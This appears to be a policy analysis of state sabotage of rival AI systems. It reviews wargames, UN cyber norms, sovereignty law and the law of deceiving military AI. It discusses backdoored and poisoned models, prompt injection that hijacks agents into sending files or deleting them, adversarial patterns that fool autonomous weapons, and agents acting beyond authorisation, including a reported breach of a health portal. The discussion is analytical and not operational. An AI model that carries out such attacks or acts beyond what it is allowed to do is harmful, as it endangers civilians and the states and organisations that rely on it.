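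The rules may explain much of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two on each of ten targets. An attacker who puts five on each of four targets wins those four, but the defender wins none of the other six because a two-token lead is not enough. The agent also responded to the American team's choices, so it could look for gaps. Real attackers often have these advantages too, but the designers built them into this exercise.

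Nobody knows what Beijing would have done in the same crisis, so the exercise did not demonstrate how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, contrary to what CSIS says. The agent's job was to attack, so its behaviour is no evidence about whether Chinese leaders would use a secret exploit, reveal it or save it. CSIS also recommends that Congress pay for more games of this kind and work with think tanks like CSIS.

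The American players' choices might be more revealing. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that they had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with private companies, and whether moving troops would deter China or provoke it. But the organisers asked reporters to leave before play began so that the lawmakers could speak freely, and CSIS's account includes little about their reasoning. The exercise does provide a plausible list of weak points, many of them in commercial software that the armed forces neither own nor control.

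### Races to advanced AI

*Intelligence Rising* is closer to MAIM's subject. In this game, governments and technology companies compete to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. It typically has four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play.

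Cyber espionage was widespread, and the theft of model files or research secrets was among the most common events. Races tended to divide players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. This supports MAIM's claim that states would not stand by while a rival pulled ahead, but it is less encouraging about stability, because the losing side carried out attacks instead of only threatening them.

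Two other patterns in the exercises complicate the theory. Several teams often reached advanced AI at about the same time, so the single winner that MAIM is meant to prevent may be less likely than it sounds. Interrupting the supply of chips slowed progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable, which is roughly what critics would expect from sabotage that does only temporary damage.

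Agreements were possible but hard to keep, and deception was common. The facilitators came to think that good outcomes often required the rival governments to guarantee each other's autonomy. Such a guarantee would address the fear that drives MAIM more directly than a threat of sabotage does, but it would be hard to verify.

These results come from a specialist's structured interviews with three senior facilitators, who answered from memory, so words such as "often" are not based on measured percentages. The facilitators include people who helped develop the game, and one of its stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. They may remember dramatic endings better than quiet ones.

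RAND runs a similar series called Day After AGI, in which players advise the American president on a crisis involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as people across most tasks. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players who believed that being first would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits the first step of the argument for MAIM, that fear of a decisive lead makes sabotage attractive. It also means that a government could reduce the pressure to attack by persuading its rival that no lead would be decisive.

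*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of another scenario in the series, in which AI agents that nobody controls carry out a worldwide cyberattack. The scenario is a useful reminder for supporters of MAIM that an apparent act of sabotage may have no state behind it.

### What a game can measure

Girven rightly describes the exercises in the RAND series, which also includes a scenario called Cyber Surprise, as evidence about human reasoning. Players may raise arguments that the designers had not expected, such as answering a vulnerability with automatic launch. Their choices can also show that a theory is incomplete. Many scholars had predicted that fear of a cyberattack would push leaders to use nuclear weapons first, but in Schneider and colleagues' game it mostly made players more careful.

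The game cannot show how often exploits would lead to nuclear use. Of the exploit-only teams, 21% used nuclear weapons, but the designers had already put them on the edge of nuclear war. A yearly risk estimate would also require knowing how often states reach that point and how often one of them holds such an exploit when they do. If states had a 1% chance of reaching it each year and one of them held an exploit one time in ten, the game's figure would imply nuclear use about once in 4,800 years. With a 5% chance and one time in two, it would be about once in 190 years. Nobody has measured either number, and real leaders, who would have to live with the consequences, might behave quite differently from players.

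Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the rates themselves, as long as teams are assigned to groups at random. If the setting made every team too bold, it should have affected those with and without an exploit about equally. Only Schneider and colleagues' study has this design. Red Kraken reported a single run, and Intelligence Rising had no comparison group, so neither can separate the effect of an attack from the effect of the scenario. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations, but more games would not solve this problem on their own, because games built on the same mistaken assumption will repeat the same error.

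The results of an exercise also depend on who plays. In Schneider and colleagues' study, 71% of the players were American, about 15% had expertise in cyber operations and 16% in nuclear matters. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. These officials are closer to the people who would decide whether to sabotage another state's AI, but their sessions dealt with criminals exploiting an AI model and did not test that decision.

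Schneider and colleagues' teams also had no live opponent, which made their results easier to compare but prevented anyone from testing a threat. A proper test of MAIM would need two human teams and an exploit against the other side's AI. The organisers could tell some teams that the exploit works nine times in ten and others that it works one time in five, and let them reveal it at the risk of losing it. If teams with the weaker exploit attacked as often as the others, overconfidence would be a serious problem for any government that collects design flaws. If teams that revealed their exploit got concessions without attacking, MAIM would have its first experimental support.

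## International law and the norms of state cyber operations

No treaty deals specifically with attacks on AI systems, so governments have to apply older rules. They are bound by the UN Charter and by customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. The UN also has voluntary norms for state behaviour online. Once fighting begins, the law of armed conflict adds more detailed rules.

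### The UN norms

Experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China, Russia and Britain, agreed on 11 norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Under one norm, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or disrupt the services it provides to the public. Under another, they should protect the integrity of supply chains and try to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". Under a third, they should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies.

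The experts added that norms do not seek to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. The norm on critical infrastructure also covers only activity that is contrary to a state's legal obligations, so a government that considers an operation lawful can say that the norm doesn't apply. Dismissing this norm would be awkward for the United States, however, which, according to CFR's *The 2015 GGE Report*, had wanted it.

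A later round of talks ended in July 2025 with the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), in which states reaffirmed the 11 norms by consensus. Its chapter on norms discusses critical infrastructure and supply chains at some length but not the reporting of vulnerabilities. States also stressed the need to secure AI systems and the data used to train them, but did not prohibit interference with either. According to Digital Watch's *UN global mechanism on cybersecurity*, the report left open the possibility of new norms but did not recommend any, and states failed to adopt a checklist for carrying out the existing ones.

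The talks now have a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that the mechanism held its first substantive session in July 2026 and works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Some members want to implement the existing norms, while others want a binding treaty. Russia pressed for binding agreements at the July session, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). States blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, many of which run networks or study attacks on them. The mechanism's chair also co-chairs the UN's new dialogue on AI governance, which may bring AI onto the mechanism's agenda, but the consensus rule makes a new norm on AI unlikely soon.

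### How the norms fit AI, and what states do

The supply-chain norm is the easiest to apply to AI, because a backdoor in a model is plainly a harmful hidden function. Guidance in Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm I* also mentions the exploitation of vulnerabilities in products. Read literally, that would cover much of what intelligence agencies do. States have not behaved as if they accepted such limits. In 2020, five years after a Russian expert helped to agree the norm, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, an American company whose customers included US government departments.

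The norm on critical infrastructure would cover an attack on the AI that runs a power grid, but it barely addresses accidents. A state that poisons web pages to weaken a rival's military model might accidentally harm a hospital in a third country. Careful design can limit such harm. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) compares Stuxnet, which spread to computers in 150 countries but had safeguards that prevented collateral damage, with Russia's NotPetya worm, which had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage. In this respect, a backdoor with a secret trigger is closer to Stuxnet, while general pollution of training data is closer to NotPetya.

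States broke this norm within six months of the experts finishing their work. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had entered US energy, water and transport networks to prepare for disrupting them in a crisis. The second case may not break the norm, because gaining access to a network does not in itself damage it.

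The norm on reporting vulnerabilities needs the most adaptation, because it was written for flaws that have remedies, and many design flaws have none. It is also weak, because a government can encourage researchers to report flaws while keeping secret the ones it finds itself. The NSA kept EternalBlue secret for more than a year and a half after the experts agreed the norm, and China restricts what researchers may tell foreigners before a fix exists. Both practices work against the norm's purpose, though neither clearly breaks its wording.

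Another norm protects the computer systems of official emergency response teams. If those teams start to rely on models such as GLM-5.2, as Hugging Face's investigators did, an attack on the model could severely disrupt their work without an attack on their own computers. The norm would be more useful if states agreed that it covers the AI tools these teams use.

### The legal thresholds

The most serious breach is violating the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. A cyber operation is usually considered force if its scale and effects resemble those of a conventional attack, such as by killing people or wrecking equipment. A separate rule forbids intervention, which means coercing another state over matters it is entitled to decide for itself, such as its elections. Propaganda alone is not normally coercion. The breach with the lowest threshold is a violation of sovereignty, a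 state's authority over its own territory, including the computers there.

In their 2025 report to the United Nations, states reaffirmed all of these principles. They agreed that an operation short of force may still violate sovereignty or the ban on intervention, "depending on the circumstances", but did not settle what those circumstances are.

Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation can be illegal solely because it violates sovereignty. The Tallinn Manual, written by independent experts at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, treats sovereignty as a rule that states can break. The experts generally agreed in the 2017 edition that physical damage on another state's territory would break it, but they were divided over lesser effects. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, rejected a separate rule for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention.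 France's defence ministry said in 2019 that merely breaking into a French system could violate French sovereignty. In 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, took a position close to Britain's. The African Union said in 2024 that a state's unauthorised access can be unlawful even if it does no harm.

The answer affects how a victim may respond. A state can respond to an unlawful act with countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts allowed in order to make the offender stop. It can respond to a lawful but unfriendly act only with steps that are lawful in themselves, such as expelling diplomats. The British view therefore gives a country more freedom to operate abroad but fewer ways to respond when others do the same to it.

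### Why states tolerate espionage

Most governments punish foreign spies at home and send their own abroad. No general treaty forbids peacetime espionage, and the Tallinn Manual concludes that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though the method used may break the law. UNIDIR's *Existing and potential threats* (2026) reports that a UN expert group had noted the use of computer networks for intelligence operations by 2010. None of the 11 UN norms of 2015 bans the practice. A government that proposed a ban would have to give up its own spying or be a hypocrite. Spying can also reassure a state that its rival isn't preparing an attack.

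In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither the US nor the Chinese government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage. The security company FireEye later reported a fall in Chinese intrusions, but it had begun in 2014, so the agreement cannot explain all of it. The United States has since accused China of breaking the agreement. The theft of a leading AI model would be hard to judge under its terms, because the model could help both an army and a commercial competitor.

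Tolerating espionage is also riskier when the target is an AI system. An intruder who can copy a model may also be able to alter it, and an owner who discovers the break-in may not be able to tell which the intruder intended. If the model helps to run an air-defence system, its owner may have to assume that the intruder meant to alter it.

### Querying a model and poisoning public data

Testing an open-weight model on one's own computers involves no contact with the country where it was developed and raises almost no questions of international law. Querying a commercial service through an ordinary account is nearly as safe legally, because the company invites customers to send queries. Testers who use false accounts to get round a ban may break the company's terms and local law. A government that shares the African Union's view could also call this unauthorised access to computers on its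 territory.

Legality depends more on what an attack does after testers find it. Someone who uses planted text to hijack an agent in his own account harms nobody else. If he plants the same text where a foreign ministry's agent will read it, and the agent sends him files, he has committed espionage, which governments mostly tolerate. If the text makes the agent delete the ministry's files, the case that the attack violates sovereignty is much stronger.

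Poisoning public data is harder to classify. A state that publishes false pages on its own websites has not broken into anything, because foreign developers collect the pages themselves. On the British view this is lawful unless it amounts to coercion, and the slanted chatbot answers that the Pravda network seems intended to produce fall well short of that. France's position gives a victim more grounds to object, because it also covers effects that a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means.

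The table applies these rules to five acts in peacetime. The entries are inferences, because no international court has ruled on any of them.

| Act | Does it violate sovereignty? | Could it be intervention or force? | Most relevant UN norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a downloaded model | No | No | Reporting of vulnerabilities |
| Querying a commercial service | Probably not, unless the access is unauthorised | No | Reporting of vulnerabilities |
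| Hijacking an agent to copy files | Disputed | Very unlikely | None clearly applies |
| Publishing pages to slant a model's answers | Probably not | Only if it coerces the other state | None clearly applies |
| Publishing pages to plant a backdoor | Disputed, and more likely once it does damage | Yes, if its use coerces the state or causes harm like that of an armed attack | Supply-chain integrity |

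The time between the act and its effect makes the last case especially difficult. A state might publish the pages two years before anyone uses the backdoor, without knowing which organisations will adopt the model. If the model causes a fatal accident, the victim state would have to find the backdoor, trace it to the pages and then trace the pages to the state that published them.

### Deceiving a military AI in war

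A country at war may deceive and attack its enemy's military systems, but it is harder to say who must protect the civilians nearby. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) begins with a plastic turtle that researchers printed in 2017 and Google's image classifier mistook for a rifle. Kwik then imagines an army that makes an enemy's autonomous weapon mistake handbags for rifles near a busy market. The weapon's owner fires the shots because of a mistake the other army caused.

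The law distinguishes ruses from attacks. Camouflage, decoys and false signals are lawful ruses, as long as they break no other rule. An attack is an act of violence against the enemy, and the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires whoever launches one to check that the target is military, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

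If a decoy draws a missile away from its target and onto a house, the strike normally still counts as an attack by the side that fired the missile. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* takes this view of a defender who deflects a weapon without directing it at anything else. A sticker or a poisoned data set is not violent in itself, and neither is hacking, but the Tallinn Manual treats a cyber operation as an attack if it foreseeably injures people or damages objects. Kwik applies this test to AI and sorts deceptions by what the deceiver wants and can foresee.

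| What the deceiver wants the weapon to do | Example | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire on its own side | A backdoor makes it see friendly tanks as hostile | Yes, so the deceiver must consider civilians nearby |
| Fire on civilians | Bags with a special pattern make shoppers look armed | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste its shots | A pattern makes it see tanks that aren't there | Yes, if injury or damage is foreseeable |
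| Ignore the deceiver's forces | Patches on uniforms hide soldiers from it | Usually not |
| Make more mistakes of any kind | Poisoned data lowers its accuracy | Only if the harm is foreseeable enough |

Under this scheme, the tyres on Russian bombers and a pattern that made a drone miss trucks would both be ordinary ruses. Some lawyers would call such a deception an attack if it did enough harm to the enemy's military operations. That would change little in practice, because a weapon that fires less often poses less danger to civilians.

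Under the Oslo Manual, a 2020 work on the law of armed conflict, an attacker's duties pass to a hacker who steers a weapon towards a chosen target, or who intends it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If the hacker only foresees that it will strike indiscriminately, those duties stay with the weapon's owner. Kwik would transfer them in this case too, because even a careful owner often cannot detect the manipulation before the weapon fires. Kwik's rule is better, since only someone who knows about the danger can take precautions against it.

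But a test based on what the deceiver foresees can reward ignorance. Suppose one unit tests its patterned cloth, learns that the enemy's drones sometimes mistake it for a rocket launcher, and so keeps it away from villages. Another unit hands out the same cloth without testing it and claims it foresaw nothing. The second unit should not have lighter duties than the first. A test based on what a reasonable commander would have found out would solve much of this problem.

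Kwik thinks poisoning is less likely than a backdoor to count as an attack, because the poisoner may not know when or where the enemy will use the system, while someone with a backdoor can choose when to trigger it. This follows from his test, but it means that the method that is harder to control may carry fewer duties towards civilians.

Suppose a drone destroys a bus because a pattern painted on a bridge made it see a tank. If the people who painted the pattern could foresee that the drone would fire on passing traffic, they were the attackers and should have weighed the danger to passengers. If they meant only to hide a gun and could not have foreseen the mistake, the drone's owner remains responsible for the strike. In either case, the owner must keep checking its systems, and if it releases one that is badly poisoned, it could be responsible for an indiscriminate attack. Even when the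 deception is only a ruse, the deceiver must take constant care to spare civilians, though it doesn't have to calculate whether the harm would be excessive.

Some deceptions might also break the ban on perfidy, which is betraying an enemy's trust by pretending to have protected status. For example, an army could make an enemy weapon classify its soldiers as civilians or Red Cross staff. Kwik prefers to read the rule as protecting people from deception, so fooling only a machine would not be perfidy. The case for perfidy is stronger if a human operator cancels a strike because the screen shows Red Cross staff. Kwik is also inclined to think that making a weapon detect nonexistent civilians on a roof is not human shielding, because it endangers no real civilians, though he accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

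His reading of perfidy could put real civilians in more danger. If armies learn that the label "civilian" is often the result of an enemy trick, they may build weapons that give it less weight. The ban on perfidy exists to prevent this loss of trust, which can happen whether the trick fools a person or a machine.

Investigators would also struggle to prove what a deceiver knew. Kwik suggests inferring it from the technique, since a backdoor that makes a weapon do one precise thing was almost certainly meant to do it. But the weapon's owner will hold the best evidence in its records, and it has an interest in blaming the enemy. Kwik is helping to draft a manual on the law of AI in warfare, a project that runs from 2025 to 2027, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Jonathan Kwik*.

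### Persistent engagement and the case for restraint

In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted a doctrine of persistent engagement. Its teams continuously try to disrupt rivals' operations, often inside foreign networks, instead of waiting for an attack serious enough to punish. The Pentagon calls this "defending forward" and kept the idea in its 2023 cyber strategy. The doctrine depends on a narrow view of sovereignty, because American teams may work in networks abroad without the host country's consent.

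Supporters of constant contact argue that rivals make steady gains through small operations that never provoke retaliation, so threats alone won't stop them. Constant contact makes those operations harder to carry out, and each side may gradually learn from it what the other will accept. It could also help a state keep its attacks on AI up to date, because a team inside a network is more likely to notice when the owner retrains a model.

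In the best-known example, Cyber Command reportedly cut off a Russian propaganda company's internet access around the 2018 US midterm elections. Officials called the operation a success, but the interruption was temporary, and nobody has shown that it changed what voters saw or did. The doctrine, which Cyber Command had already adopted, also did not prevent Russian intelligence from carrying out the SolarWinds operation.

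Critics, including Jason Healey, warn that a rival may see forward defence as aggression and respond in kind. Cyber operations have seldom led to military conflict so far, which supporters cite as evidence that engagement is safe, but most of those operations involved ordinary networks. A government that found American hackers inside its air-defence AI would have more reason to fear an invasion, and in Schneider and colleagues' wargame, most teams with an exploit used it once the neighbour invaded.

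The evidence that restraint works is weak. Destructive cyberattacks between major powers have been rare in peacetime, but this could be because of the norms, fear of retaliation or a lack of anything to gain. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, writes that great-power rivalry and new technology have outpaced efforts to agree on norms. A state that held back alone also could not be sure that its rivals would do the same.

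The two approaches conflict less if restraint applies to particular targets. The United States could keep disrupting hackers' servers abroad while promising not to hack AI in nuclear command systems or hospitals. Such a promise would be hard to verify, but a state that broke it would have more trouble dismissing the intrusion as routine.

### The American-Chinese channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no start date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel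 or what information each side would share.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger for using the channel is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Australia says that an OpenAI agent has already breached a government health data portal. Triolo adds that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on when to tell each other. In the same article, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI.

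The channel should be more useful for accidents than for deliberate sabotage. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital by mistake, Washington would have a strong reason to explain quickly, before Beijing took it for a state attack. A government that had secretly poisoned a Chinese model would have no reason to report it. Beijing might stay silent too, though it could use the channel to ask about a suspicious failure.

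On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. Discussing these methods could reduce accidents, but methods for finding a model's weaknesses also help attackers, so each side will probably keep its best ones to itself.

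Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but mentions no agreement on military decisions. Bessent also said that the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to stay ahead. Washington still seems to want to win the AI race, despite the dialogue and the channel.

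If both countries kept people in charge of major military decisions, an operator could sometimes catch an error that an enemy had caused in an AI system. He might notice that a supposed rocket launcher was a market stall. But he would often see only what the system showed him, and a good deception could fool him too. His presence would also strengthen the legal case against some tricks, because an army that disguised its soldiers as Red Cross staff would then be deceiving a person.
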